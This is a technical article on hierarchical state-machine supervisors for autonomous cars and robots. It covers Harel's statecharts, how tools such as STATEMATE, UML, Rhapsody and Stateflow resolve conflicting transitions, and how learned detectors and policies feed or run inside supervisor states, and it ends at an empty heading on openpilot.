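# Hierarchical state-machine supervisors around learned components in autonomous vehicles and robots: design, failure modes and verification

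## What a supervising state machine is and why learned components are put under one

A supervising state machine is hand-written logic that determines which behaviour may control a robot or vehicle, and when that behaviour must give way to another or to a stop. Many of the parts under it are learned components, which are trained on data, such as an object detector, a model that predicts where a pedestrian will walk, or a policy that turns camera images into steering. The supervisor is a finite list of states and the permitted moves between them, so a reader can in principle check it line by line.

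In a hierarchical state machine, states can contain other states. This grouping keeps a large supervisor short enough to read and lets one rule apply in many situations, including some that its author never considered.

### A robot with three states

A plain finite state machine is in exactly one state at any time. In *Statecharts*, the paper that introduced hierarchical state machines, Harel (1987) describes a transition as a move from state A to state B when an event occurs in A and a certain condition is true at that moment. The event is the trigger and the condition is the guard. A state machine can also perform actions, such as switching on a motor. In the widely used UML standard, a state can have one behaviour that runs on entry, another that runs on exit, and an activity that starts once the entry behaviour has finished (*Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*,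 2026). In a robot, that activity is typically a controller. The tutorial *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026) uses the example of putting a cube in a drawer. Each state has its own simple control law, which the robot follows until a sensed condition triggers the move to the next state.

Chang and Zhu give a smaller example in *Hierarchical Finite State Machine (HFSM) & Behavior Tree (BT)*, slides for a Stanford robotics course. Their robot avoids obstacles with three states and three triggers. Each cell below gives the next state.

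| Current state | Obstacle on the left | Obstacle on the right | Path free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | Turn right | Turn left | No change |
| Turn left | Turn right | No change | Moving straight |
| Turn right | No change | Turn left | Moving straight |

Suppose the robot is in the "moving straight" state and its sensors report an obstacle on the right. That event triggers a transition to "turn left", and the robot turns until the sensors report a free path, then returns to "moving straight". If the sensors report an obstacle on the right again during the turn, the state doesn't change. The same event has different effects in different states, and the current state is the robot's only record of what happened before.

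The slides have no guards, but a designer worried about the robot tipping over might add one that allows the left turn only below a certain speed. If the trigger arrived at a higher speed, the guard would block the turn and the robot would continue straight towards the obstacle, unless the designer had added another transition for that case.

Even without guards, this robot has a fault. Chang and Zhu note that a concave obstacle can make it swing back and forth between turning left and turning right. In a corner, each turn brings the other wall into view, and the table's entry for that wall triggers the opposite turn. Engineers call rapid switching of this kind chattering. No single entry in the table is wrong, but the robot keeps alternating between two of them.

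### Super-states and generalised transitions

A machine with *n* states can have up to *n*(*n* − 1) transitions between different states: six for three states, 380 for twenty. Few real machines use them all, but a robot that must react quickly to many events uses a lot of them, and anyone who adds a state has to consider how it connects to every other state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes hierarchy as one way to limit this growth, along with merging redundant states and building a large machine from smaller ones.

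*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) defines a super-state as a state that contains two or more states, called sub-states. One of these is the starting sub-state, which becomes active whenever a transition leads to the super-state as a whole. In Chang and Zhu's robot, "turn left" and "turn right" can be grouped into a super-state called "avoidance". Both have a transition to "moving straight" when the path is free, and a single transition from "avoidance" can replace the two.

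Saving one arrow makes little difference, but the saving grows with the number of sub-states. In Harel's running example, a diagram of his own digital wristwatch, two arrows replace six in one part and one arrow replaces nine in another.

Under Harel's rule, an arrow that leaves a super-state stands for arrows leaving every sub-state inside it, wherever the arrow leads. Colledanchise and Ögren use "generalised transition" more narrowly, for a transition between two super-states. Harel's broader rule is more useful for safety because the most important safety transitions often lead to one simple state, such as "stopped". Harel gives the example of an ejection seat, where pulling the yellow handle must eject the pilot in every airborne state. A designer who drew that transition separately for each airborne state might forget one, and the handle would then do nothing in that state. Drawing it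 once, from a super-state called "airborne", rules out that omission.

The same property can also be a drawback, because the handle will work in any sub-state a colleague later adds to "airborne", whether or not anyone has considered if it should.

Harel's second device lets a machine be in several states at once, one from each of several side-by-side components. A vehicle could have one component for its driving manoeuvre and another for the health of its sensors. This also shortens the description. Two components of a thousand states each need two thousand states on paper, while the equivalent plain machine needs a million, one for each combination. Harel explains in *Statecharts in the Making*, a later account of the invention, that neither device adds expressive power, since anyone can flatten a hierarchical machine into a plain one that behaves identically. The case for hierarchy is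 therefore that it helps people write, read and change the machine.

### From a fighter aircraft to driverless cars

The idea came from a documentation problem. In December 1982 Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, began consulting one day a week at Israel Aircraft Industries, which was developing a fighter called the Lavi. The avionics team had specified the aircraft's behaviour in two volumes of prose, each 900 to 1,000 pages long. Harel would ask what happened when the pilot pressed a certain button on the stick, and the engineers would find the clause. He would then ask whether that was still true with an infra-red missile locked on a ground target, and they would find a different answer in the other volume. By the eighth or ninth question, Harel recalls, even the air force team that had set the requirements often had no answer.

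Harel first described the behaviour in structured text about states inside states, with sketches in the margin to explain it. The engineers argued over the sketches and ignored the text, so the sketches became the specification. Harel tells of an air force pilot who walked in on a meeting, having never seen a state diagram, looked at a complicated one on the blackboard for a minute or two and correctly pointed out an arrow that went to the wrong place. This is some evidence that people can read these diagrams, but it is one anecdote from their inventor, and a misplaced arrow is the easiest kind of mistake to see.

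Robotics adopted state machines on a large scale through competitions run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, driverless cars had to complete missions in a mock town among other moving vehicles while obeying California's traffic rules. *A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) reports that most teams controlled behaviour with finite state machines combined with rules of thumb for particular driving scenarios. One of these teams was from the California Institute of Technology, whose car, Alice, used a state machine to identify the current traffic situation so that the planner could apply the right rules (Du Toit, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, *Situational Reasoning for Road Driving in an Urban Environment*).

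Robots other than cars have also used hierarchical state machines. SMACH, an early package for the Robot Operating System, let users define these machines and run them on a robot. Team ViGIR extended SMACH into FlexBE for the DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2012 to 2015, which simulated disaster response. *Flexible Behavior Trees* (2022) explains that they did this because the robot worked in a team with humans, who needed to interrupt its behaviours and rearrange them as conditions changed.

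*Towards Full Automated Drive in Urban Environments* (2017) describes the top-level state machine of a demonstration car at the GoMentum test site in California. It has five main states. The car starts in NOT_READY, moves to ROUTE_PLAN when the user enters a destination, and moves to GO once it has a route. STOP covers the times when the car has to halt. Any error that the rest of the state machine does not handle leads to ERROR, which ends automated driving. The safety of that state depends on what happens after automated driving ends.

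Most of this evidence concerns research vehicles. *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (2020) found that most automated vehicles that had succeeded in the Urban Challenge or in tests on public roads used state machines, though it considers plain state machines suitable only for simple systems with few manoeuvres. Companies rarely publish their internal architecture, so outsiders can usually only infer that a commercial vehicle uses a state machine.

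### What the supervisor does not do

A supervisor is distinct from the planner that computes a path. Paden and colleagues divide the decision-making of a typical self-driving car into four layers. Route planning picks the roads. A behavioural layer picks the current driving task, such as stopping at a stop line, watching the other vehicles and proceeding when it is the car's turn. Motion planning turns that task into a path or trajectory that the car can physically follow without hitting anything. Feedback control operates the steering, throttle and brake, and corrects errors along the way.

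The supervisor belongs in the behavioural layer. It chooses a behaviour and leaves the shape of the path and the steering angle to the layers below. Boss, the Carnegie Mellon car that won the Urban Challenge, was divided this way. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes its behavioural layer, which decided when to change lanes, judged precedence at intersections and handled recovery from errors. This layer passed the motion planner a goal, such as a position further along a lane. The planner generated candidate trajectories towards that goal and scored them on criteria including smoothness and distance from obstacles. A separate vehicle controller executed the best-scoring trajectory.

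The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because a dangerous lane change may come from a supervisor that allowed it at the wrong moment or from a planner that drew the path too close to another car. But Paden and colleagues call the boundaries "rather blurred", and a learned driving policy can blur them further by going straight from sensor data to a trajectory.

### Why engineers supervise learned components

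Engineers use learned detectors to find pedestrians mainly because nobody has a complete written specification of what a pedestrian looks like. The lack of a specification also makes these detectors hard to check. Testers can measure how often a detector agrees with human labels on a set of images, but they cannot compare its output with a full definition of the right answer. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, says that machine learning suits tasks where the route to a decision is poorly understood or hard to state in logic, and that its results are much harder to inspect than explicit rules.

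The errors of a learned component are also statistical. Take a hypothetical detector that processes ten images a second and misses a visible pedestrian in one image out of 100,000, which on average is one miss every 2.8 hours of driving. These misses tend to cluster, because consecutive images show nearly the same scene from nearly the same angle, and whatever caused one miss is still there in the next image. The car therefore can't rely on the next image, a tenth of a second later, to correct a miss, as it could if misses were independent. A designer can infer little from an average error rate about the longest run of errors the car will have to handle.

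Retraining a network on new data can change all of its parameters, and a detector that improves on average may get worse at some case it used to handle. Test results for the old version are therefore only indirect evidence about the new one. A programmer who edits one rule in a state machine, by contrast, can see which transitions the edit affects. A hand-written supervisor also stays the same when the network is retrained, so engineers can hold the behaviour of at least one part of the system fixed.

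Luckcuck recommends using explicit logic for high-level decisions, confining learning to the functions that need it, and designing the architecture so that a failure in a learned part does not spread to the whole system. Luckcuck's position paper argues for this arrangement but does not measure its effects. The arrangement is also vulnerable because many of a supervisor's triggers come from learned perception. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the event "pedestrian ahead" never occurs, and the state machine stays in the wrong state even if its own logic is correct.

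Three terms describe how a supervisor handles problems it can recognise. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, that the system is designed for; the supervisor should stop the system from operating outside it. A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted or verified controller that takes over from the learned one. The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped condition that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. Despite the name, a vehicle in this condition may still be in considerable danger, for example if it has stopped in a fast lane.

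The importance of these mechanisms varies with the level of automation. In Paden and colleagues' summary of the industry's scale, a level 3 car relies on a human to take over when it leaves the conditions it can handle, while a level 4 car must keep itself safe even if the human does not respond.

### Two claims about hierarchy

The first claim is that hierarchy makes supervision analysable. Harel wrote that his diagrams make "even very large specifications manageable and comprehensible". A supervisor also has finitely many states, so a computer can explore every reachable one and test whether a stated property always holds, a technique known as model checking. This depends more on finiteness than on hierarchy, since a state machine without hierarchy but with the same behaviour can be checked too. The result covers only the supervisor, unless someone finds a way to describe the learned components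 as well.

The second claim is that hierarchy hides interactions between layers. The 1987 paper warns of "subtle contradictions" that come from depth. A state is subject to its own transitions and to those of every super-state around it, so one event can trigger transitions to two different states, and a further rule has to settle which one fires. Colledanchise and Ögren add that the sub-tasks in a hierarchical machine often still depend on each other, which they see as a reason to prefer behaviour trees, an alternative way to organise switching between tasks.

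Suppose a car's supervisor has a super-state called "driving", with one generalised transition that makes the car brake to a stop in its lane on a sensor fault. The engineer who drew it was thinking of city streets. A year later, a colleague adds a sub-state for crossing railway tracks, tests it, and finds that it works. But the new sub-state inherits the transition from "driving", so a sensor fault during a crossing could stop the car on the tracks. The sub-state's own diagram doesn't show this transition because it is drawn one level up, on the border of "driving".

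## How a nested state machine picks its next state

The sensor fault could stop a car on railway tracks because its arrow starts at the border of "driving" and so also applies in the crossing sub-state. The engineer who wrote the crossing might have been able to override that arrow with one inside the sub-state, depending on the software that runs the machine, because tools differ in which of two competing arrows they fire.

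### A supervisor for a car

A hypothetical driverless car has a supervisor with three super-states. DRIVE contains eight sub-states for normal traffic: keeping in lane, changing lanes, approaching a stop line, crossing an intersection, yielding to a pedestrian, passing a parked vehicle, waiting for a bus, and parking. DEGRADED applies when the car has lost something it needs, and its sub-states are driving slowly, pulling over, and stopping in lane. STOPPED has one sub-state for a car at the kerb and one for a car standing in traffic.

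The car waits when a bus has halted at a stop ahead of it. When a learned detector reports that the bus has pulled away, the trigger "resume" returns the car to lane keeping, a transition that lies entirely inside DRIVE.

A sensor fault, a lost position or an overheating computer must take the car out of DRIVE, whichever of its eight sub-states is active. Three arrows from the border of DRIVE, one for each fault, cover all the sub-states and would also cover a ninth. Drawing the arrows from each sub-state instead would take 3 × 8 = 24, and a ninth sub-state would add three more. Van Mierlo and Vangheluwe (2020), in a tutorial also titled *Statecharts*, flatten such a machine by copying each arrow that leaves an outer state onto the states inside it, level by level, which here produces all 24 arrows.

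DRIVE's initial sub-state is lane keeping. A designer can bypass it by drawing an arrow straight to another sub-state.

### Parallel regions

Two more regions run alongside the main one. The first tracks the sensors and has four states: all working, camera lost, lidar lost and radar lost. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.) The second tracks the radio link to a remote operator, which is good, weak or lost. While the car is in DRIVE, it is in one state from each region, so the 8 + 4 + 3 = 15 states in the diagram give 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 combinations. An exhaustive check has to account for all of them. A fifth sensor state would add another 24.

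Some of the 96 combinations are unwanted, such as a lane change with the lidar lost. Harel's notation lets a guard test which state another region is in, so the designer can allow a lane change only while the sensor region is in "all working". This guard stops a new lane change from starting, but one already under way when the lidar fails needs a separate transition.

Regions can also combine in ways that surprise the user. Suppose the user of Harel's wristwatch is setting the month and holds down two buttons, one after the other. The watch returns to the time display with the month advanced by one, starts beeping and turns on its light. Separate regions handle the display, the beep test and the light, and each responds to the buttons as drawn.

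### Returning to where the car was

Suppose the lidar recovers and the car may leave DEGRADED. An arrow to the border of DRIVE puts the car in lane keeping, the initial sub-state. That is wrong if the car had been waiting for a bus, because the bus may still be there. An arrow to a history state instead returns the machine to whichever sub-state of DRIVE was active last, or to the initial one if none is recorded.

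The same history mechanism is dangerous for a lane change. Suppose the car left DRIVE halfway through the manoeuvre, perhaps twenty seconds ago, and the gap it was moving into has gone. The danger depends on how many levels of state the history records. Suppose a designer later splits lane change into two sub-states, "checking the gap" and "moving across", with the check as the initial one. Shallow history records only the top level, so the car returns to lane change and starts with the check. With deep history, which records every level, the car returns directly to "moving across" without checking the gap again.

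Not every tool offers both shallow and deep history. In Rhapsody, a tool that generates production code from state machines, history is always deep, as Harel and Kugler describe in *The Rhapsody Semantics of Statecharts*. Re-entry through history also skips the actions on the initial arrows, so a check placed on one of those arrows wouldn't run. Harel's original design includes an action that erases history, which the watch uses when its battery dies. A car designer could use this action to erase DRIVE's history on every arrow into STOPPED, but the version of Rhapsody that Harel and Kugler describe doesn't have it. The UML standard supports both depths, although Fecher, Kyas and Schönborn found its 2.0 version ambiguous about what history states mean.

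### One step, from trigger to rest

A state machine moves in steps. Van Mierlo and Vangheluwe describe the procedure for STATEMATE, the tool that implements Harel's original diagrams, and Harel and Kugler describe it for Rhapsody. The two procedures differ in detail but share the same outline. Suppose the car is changing lanes when the trigger "sensor fault" arrives from the lidar.

1. Collect the candidates. The tool looks for arrows that leave an active state and have "sensor fault" as their trigger. There are two. One leads from DRIVE to DEGRADED, and the other, in the sensor region, from "all working" to "lidar lost".
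2. Test the guards. The arrow from DRIVE has the guard "the car needs this sensor", which is true. The tool tests the guards of the candidates before it runs their actions, so an arrow's own action cannot affect whether that arrow fires.
3. Resolve conflicts. Two arrows conflict if both would make the machine leave the same state. These two belong to different regions and leave different states, so both fire.
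4. Run the exit and entry actions. The machine leaves states from the inside outwards: lane change switches off the indicator, then DRIVE stops the normal planner. Next comes the action on the arrow itself, a message to the remote operator. The machine then enters states from the outside inwards: DEGRADED caps the speed at 20 km/h, and its initial sub-state, slow driving, starts a controller.
5. Settle. Some arrows have no trigger and fire as soon as their guard is true. If one leads from slow driving to stopping in lane with the guard "no working view ahead", the car may take it at once. The step ends when no such arrow can fire.

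The last stage can run forever if transitions without triggers form a loop. Rhapsody detects an endless loop at run time and halts execution. Halting is reasonable for a desktop program, but in a car it would leave the learned components without a supervisor unless something outside the state machine detected the halt.

Harel's theory treats actions as instantaneous, but in Rhapsody a step lasts as long as its actions take. Harel and Kugler note that a machine can spend some time in a super-state before it enters any sub-state. Suppose a car is halfway across a lane marking when the entry action of DEGRADED has to wait for a reply from the brake computer. The planner for normal driving has already stopped, and the controller for slow driving hasn't started. A designer should therefore keep entry actions short and make sure a controller is running throughout the transition.

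Tools also differ on when one region can react to another. For example, if the lidar stops sending data, the sensor region might raise a "sensor fault" event for the main region to react to. In Harel's 1987 paper, the main region reacts in the same instant. In STATEMATE, it reacts in the next small step. In Rhapsody, the event joins a queue, and the main region reacts only after the tool has finished the current step and every event ahead in the queue. If five events are ahead and each takes 20 milliseconds, a car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 1.5 metres before its supervisor begins to react.

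### The inner arrow or the outer one

The lane-change example had no conflicting arrows. In his 1987 paper, Harel only told designers to avoid conflicts between an inner and an outer arrow. Later tools adopted opposite rules for resolving them, with some following the inner arrow and others the outer one.

When two arrows conflict, STATEMATE takes the one with the higher scope. An arrow's scope is the smallest super-state that contains both its ends and stays active while it fires. The scope of the "resume" arrow is DRIVE, and the scope of the fault arrow from DRIVE to DEGRADED is the whole machine, so STATEMATE takes the fault arrow. UML and Rhapsody take the arrow that starts in the more deeply nested state, which is "resume".

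Jaroslav Gergic of IBM objected to UML's inner-first rule in an issue filed with OMG, which maintains the standard. Gergic (2005) describes an electrical device with two top-level states, ON and OFF, and a "power_off" arrow from ON to OFF. Under the rule, a designer can give one of ON's sub-states an arrow that starts and ends in that sub-state and is also triggered by "power_off". The inner arrow then always takes priority, so the device keeps working after someone has switched it off. Gergic adds that the danger grows when the sub-state has its own diagram, because a reader of the top-level diagram sees only an arrow that appears to work. OMG closed the issue, UML22-132, by adding a clarification to UML 2.2 but kept the inner-first rule. Altair's *Transition firing priority*, a help page for a 2025 product, still states it.

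An even smaller edit can cause the same problem. In Rhapsody, a state can have a reaction that runs an action without leaving the state. According to Harel and Kugler, the inner-first rule covers these reactions as well as arrows. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often sensors fail at bus stops and adds a reaction to "waiting for a bus" that logs each sensor fault. While the car waits for a bus, a sensor fault now triggers the log entry instead of the arrow from DRIVE to DEGRADED.

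Harel and Kugler defend the inner-first rule by analogy with object-oriented programming, where a specialised class can replace behaviour it inherits from a general one. A designer would want this at the railway crossing. Under the inner-first rule, the crossing sub-state could have its own arrow for a sensor fault, leading to "clear the tracks, then stop", and that arrow would override the inherited stop. Under the outer-first rule, the engineer would have to change the arrow on the border of DRIVE, for instance by adding a guard that blocks it during a crossing. However, the inner-first rule also lets a sub-state's designer disable a general rule that should apply. For faults, Gergic's objection is more serious than Harel and Kugler's defence, because sub-states that need an exception are rarer than sub-states whose designer hasn't thought about the fault.

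### A sensor fault and "resume" at the same moment

Suppose the car is in the state "waiting for a bus" when the bus pulls away and, at the same instant, the lidar stops sending data. The first event enables a transition from that state to lane keeping, and the second enables one to DEGRADED, but only one of them can fire.

In STATEMATE, two events can occur in a single step. Here the fault transition takes priority because it has the higher scope, so the car enters DEGRADED and moves off at no more than 20 km/h.

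UML and Rhapsody handle events one at a time, so if "resume" and "sensor fault" are separate events, the priority rule never applies and the outcome depends on which event is handled first. If the fault is first, the car enters DEGRADED, where "resume" matches no transition and has no effect. If "resume" is first, the car enters lane keeping, runs the entry actions there and starts to accelerate, then enters DEGRADED in the next step.

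The priority rule does apply when a single event enables both arrows. This happens in a supervisor that tests conditions such as "bus gone" and "lidar silent" at a fixed rate, say ten times a second. Each clock tick is an event, and both guards are true on the same tick. Under the inner-first rule, the car enters lane keeping. If "lidar silent" is still true on the next tick and no other inner arrow can fire, the supervisor takes the fault arrow a tenth of a second late. If the lidar software reported the fault for only one tick, the fault is lost, and the car drives at normal speed with a dead sensor.

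| How the two arrive | Outer arrow first | Inner arrow first |
|---|---|---|
| On the same tick, and the fault stays true | DEGRADED | Lane keeping, then DEGRADED one tick later |
| On the same tick, with the fault true for that tick only | DEGRADED | Lane keeping; the fault is lost |
| As queued events, "resume" first | Lane keeping, then DEGRADED | Lane keeping, then DEGRADED |
| As queued events, fault first | DEGRADED | DEGRADED |

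The top right cell assumes that the inner arrows eventually stop firing. If the car is chattering between two sub-states of DRIVE, as the obstacle-avoiding robot did in its corner, an inner arrow can fire on every tick and the fault arrow may never fire.

STATEMATE's outer-first rule also fails to settle conflicts between arrows with the same scope. Suppose the designer adds an arrow from "waiting for a bus" straight to STOPPED, for a passenger who presses the exit button. This arrow crosses the border of DRIVE, so its scope is the whole machine, like that of the lidar-failure arrow. If the passenger presses the button as the lidar fails, the rule cannot choose between the two arrows. Harel and Kugler use a diagram of this shape to show that STATEMATE's choice is then non-deterministic, while Rhapsody picks the arrow that starts deeper.

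### One drawing, three outcomes

*UML Vs. Classical Vs. Rhapsody Statecharts* (Crane and Dingel, 2005) compares the three families and gives an example of a small machine that ends in a different state under each. The machine starts in state A with a variable *x* equal to 0. When event *e* occurs, an outer arrow leads to D. An inner arrow sets *x* to 1 and leads to a branch, which goes to B if *x* is below 1 and to C otherwise. STATEMATE takes the outer arrow and ends in D. UML takes the inner arrow but evaluates the branch with the original value of *x*, so it ends in B. Rhapsody also takes the inner arrow, but in this example it reaches the branch after *x* has changed, so it ends in C.

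Statechart variants also differ in whether they run an arrow's actions in sequence or in parallel. Suppose *x* is 0 and an arrow has two actions, "add 1 to *x*" and "set *y* to 5 times *x*". UML and Rhapsody run them in sequence, so *y* becomes 5. STATEMATE runs them in parallel, both with the old value of *x*, so *y* becomes 0. If *y* were a car's speed limit, the same diagram would let the car move in UML and Rhapsody but not in STATEMATE.

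Crane and Dingel sort the differences by how easily someone would notice them. Some affect only the symbols. Others make a diagram illegal in the second tool, which rejects it. The worst leave the diagram legal but change what it does. The inverted priority rule is one of these, so a syntax check won't catch it when a team moves a supervisor from one tool to another. Their example of the rule is a little misleading because it has two different events competing in UML, which by their account handles events one at a time. The inversion is clear only when one event enables both arrows, as *e* does in the diagram with three endings.

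Stateflow, MathWorks' state-machine tool for control software, uses a fourth scheme. According to MathWorks' *Execution of a Stateflow Chart*, a chart wakes at each time step or when it receives an event, and works from the outside inwards. It first tests the arrows that leave the outer state. If none of them can fire, it runs that state's continuing actions and goes on to the active sub-state. In the running example, Stateflow tests the fault arrow before it reaches "waiting for a bus", so the fault takes priority over both "resume" and the passenger's exit button. STATEMATE leaves the conflict between the fault and the exit button undecided.

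When several arrows leave the same state, Stateflow tests them in numbered order. By default it numbers them in the order in which the designer drew them, though the designer can change this, as MathWorks' *Evaluate Transitions* explains. If the "position lost" and "sensor fault" arrows lead to different states, the next state of a car with both faults therefore depends by default on which arrow was drawn first. An older Stateflow convention tested arrows clockwise from the twelve o'clock position on the state, so tidying a diagram could change its behaviour. Stateflow also numbers parallel regions and runs them one after another, by default in the order in which they were created, according to MathWorks' *Control Parallel State Execution Order*.

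| Tool or standard | Inner arrow against outer arrow | Two arrows from the same state |
|---|---|---|
| STATEMATE | Higher scope wins | Warns, then picks one arbitrarily |
| UML | Inner wins | Left open |
| Rhapsody | Inner wins | Refuses to generate code if it detects the conflict |
| Stateflow | Outer wins | Lowest number wins |
| Altair's tool | Inner wins | Lowest number wins |

Rhapsody's refusal does not keep every conflict out of the running code. When two arrows have the same trigger but different guards, the tool generally cannot determine in advance whether both guards will ever be true at the same time.

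The UML standard still has gaps. Dosogne (2006) asked OMG what happens when a state has both a reaction that stays in the state and a transition that leaves it, with the same trigger and no guards. He found no answer in the text, and OMG lists the issue as open. OMG also published *Precise Semantics of UML State Machines* (2019), which defines execution in much more detail and includes a test suite. But a tool that claims to support UML does not necessarily follow the standard. Kanai and Abadi write in a white paper for IBM that UML and Rhapsody evolved in parallel and diverged. Rhapsody 8.0, for example, had no native support for the continuing activity that a UML state can run, which is where a robot's designer would put the controller.

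### Design rules and their costs

The simplest protection is to reserve the fault triggers. No sub-state of DRIVE may have an arrow or a reaction for "sensor fault", "position lost" or "overheating", and a script rejects any diagram that breaks this rule. This prevents both the power-off problem and the log-entry problem, whichever tool the team uses. However, the railway-crossing sub-state can no longer handle its own faults. Its exception has to go into a guard on the general arrow from DRIVE's border, and each exception makes that arrow harder to read. The rule also doesn't cover "resume", a legitimate inner trigger that can fire on the same tick as a fault.

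To cover that case, the designer can add "and no fault is present" to the guard of every inner arrow. Van Mierlo and Vangheluwe describe this technique, along with explicit priority numbers, as precise but tedious. The added conditions bring back the repetition that super-states were supposed to remove. If DRIVE contains 20 inner arrows, the designer has to write the condition 20 times, and an engineer who later adds another arrow without it reopens the gap.

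A simpler measure is to latch faults, so that "lidar silent" stays true until the supervisor has acted on it. If the outer transition loses a conflict, it is then normally delayed by one tick, because the fault is still recorded. Latching needs a rule for clearing the fault, and if that rule is too strict, a single glitch leaves the car in DEGRADED for the rest of the trip. Latching also doesn't help a machine that is chattering, because the outer transition may never be taken.

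Some tools let the designer choose the priority rule. The state-machine tool from itemis tests inner states first by default, and one annotation makes the whole chart test outer states first. Outer-first order suits the fault arrows, but it applies to every super-state in the chart, so sub-states also can't override harmless general behaviour, such as the response to a slow vehicle ahead.

LieberLieber's *Transition priorities* recommends merging competing arrows that leave the same state into one arrow that leads to a branch, so that a reader can see the choice in one place. The guards on the branches must then exclude one another, because tools such as Rhapsody choose arbitrarily if two are true. Keeping the guards exclusive gets harder with each new branch. MathWorks' *jc_0772*, a modelling guideline for Stateflow, classes any path that can never run as an error. This catches an unconditional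 arrow with a low number, which blocks every arrow after it, but it can't detect that two working arrows are in the wrong order.

A team can also test the tool directly by drawing a super-state with one sub-state, giving each an arrow with the same trigger, and seeing which fires. A second diagram can put a reaction in the sub-state, and a third can have an inner arrow that crosses the super-state's border. The tests take an afternoon, and the team has to repeat them after every upgrade and whenever it moves a supervisor to another tool. They show which rule the tool follows, but somebody still has to check the supervisor for places where that rule gives the wrong result.

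## Where learned components sit in the machine

The supervisor at the bus stop relied on one learned component, a detector whose report that the bus had gone became the trigger "resume". A learned component can also be a policy that drives the car while a state is active, a selector that chooses the next state, or a monitor that raises a trigger when something in the rest of the system seems wrong. Each kind of component exchanges different signals with the supervisor, and its errors have different consequences.

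### Detectors and predictors that feed guards

In Autoware, an open-source driving system, hand-written planning modules get most of their information about traffic from perception. Autoware's *Planning component design* lists these inputs as detected objects, the state of each traffic light, a grid of occupied and hidden areas, and the raw positions of obstacles. The traffic-light planning module finds the lights on the car's path and decides whether to stop. The crosswalk module slows or stops the car for a pedestrian. Many of the perception modules, such as the lidar object detectors, already use learned models, according to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*.

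An entry in the object list might be "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, walking left at 1.4 metres a second". A guard treats that entry as fact, so its designer relies on the list being complete and up to date. A timer can detect when the list stops arriving but not when a pedestrian is missing from it, because a detector that has overlooked someone can keep publishing an empty list ten times a second, just as it would on an empty road.

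The raw obstacle positions are a partial remedy. According to Autoware's documentation, they are more primitive than the detected objects, and planning uses them for emergency stops and other safety functions. A network may fail to recognise a person carrying a large sheet of cardboard, but the lidar still returns points from the cardboard, and an emergency-stop guard that tests for points can trigger without identifying the object. The drawback is false alarms, since exhaust steam can return points too.

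A predictor adds another source of error, because a correct detection can still lead to a wrong forecast. It can also affect when the supervisor runs. The *Planning Component Introduction* for Apollo, Baidu's driving platform, describes how new messages carrying predicted obstacles and the vehicle's status and position trigger each round of planning. In a design like this, the planner may stop evaluating its guards if the predictor stops sending messages, so a timeout for the predictor belongs outside the planner.

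Apollo's rule-based planner is a two-layer state machine. The outer layer consists of scenarios, such as following a lane or pulling over. Each scenario has one or more stages, and each stage runs a list of planning tasks, as 42HOW's *Analysis of Baidu Apollo 7.0 Planning Algorithm Framework (Dry Goods)* explains. Lane following has a single stage with many tasks.

Pulling over has an approach stage and two kinds of retry stage. During the approach, according to Apollo's *PARKING SCENARIO*, the software compares the car's distance along the lane, sideways offset and heading with those of the target. If the errors are within their thresholds, it marks the parking as complete. Otherwise, it adds a virtual barrier that makes the car pause at a better position. This test uses the car's own position and needs no object recognition, but checking whether the kerb is free depends on perception. A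 team can sort all of a supervisor's guards by whether they depend on a learned output, since a perception error can open or block only those that do.

A false detection can also interrupt a manoeuvre that was going well. *Nested scenarios in planning for autonomous driving vehicles*, a patent of June 2023, covers a planner in which one driving scenario interrupts another. When the interrupting scenario ends, the original one resumes at its remaining stages with its saved planning and control data. This is equivalent to the history mechanism and carries the same risk that the vehicle resumes a manoeuvre after the gap it needed has closed. A detector that briefly reports a pedestrian who isn't there could cause both the interruption and the return.

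### A learned policy inside a state

When a learned policy runs inside a state, the supervisor decides when the policy may drive, and the policy outputs a trajectory or direct commands. Autoware 2.0.0 lets the user choose the planner when starting the software. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* describes two options: the default rule-based planner and the Diffusion Planner, a network that generates trajectories from the tracked objects, traffic-light states, map, route and the car's own motion. Both planners output trajectories in the same format, and these pass through a hand-written validator before they reach the controller.

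The designer relies on the policy being competent wherever its state can be active. Guards determine when the state can be active, but the policy's competence depends on its training data, and nothing ensures that the two match. For example, a supervisor might allow lane keeping in heavy rain even though the training data contains almost none. The policy will still produce a well-formed trajectory, and the supervisor can't detect from the format that the policy has had little training in those conditions. The designer can exclude heavy rain with a guard based on the operational design domain, or check each trajectory after the policy produces it.

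According to its planning documentation, Autoware keeps validation independent of the planning modules so that a minimum level of safety remains when someone changes them. But a validator that checks trajectories for collisions against the detector's object list still depends on the detector. It can catch a planner that steers into a listed pedestrian, but it will approve a path through one the detector missed.

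Changing the planner also changes the supervisor's inputs. According to Autoware's *diffusion planner* page, the setting that selects the Diffusion Planner also replaces the validator's input and the diagnostics graph. The graph determines which faults make autonomous driving unavailable. A team that has tested its fault handling with the rule-based planner therefore has to test it again with the learned one, even if the state machine is unchanged.

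Switching between learned policies is especially delicate in walking robots. A hypothetical four-legged robot might have separate policies for walking, climbing stairs and getting up after a fall. If training for the stair policy always began with four feet on the ground, switching to it in mid-stride starts it in a posture that was absent from its training. The robot may then fall during the switch even if both policies pass their own tests. The designer can add a brief standing state between walking and climbing, or a guard that checks the robot's posture and speed. Neither helps a robot that is already slipping and has no time to stand still, so the transition to the fall policy has to work from almost any posture.

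A supervisor can take control away from a policy without relying on the policy to respond. *State Machine*, UM Driverless' documentation for a self-driving kart, describes a state machine that selects which source of velocity commands reaches the wheels, based on the mission chosen on the dashboard and whether the autonomous system is allowed to drive. Once the state machine selects another source, a frozen or faulty policy can keep sending commands without moving the kart, but a moving vehicle still needs a person or another controller to drive it.

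### openpilot's five states

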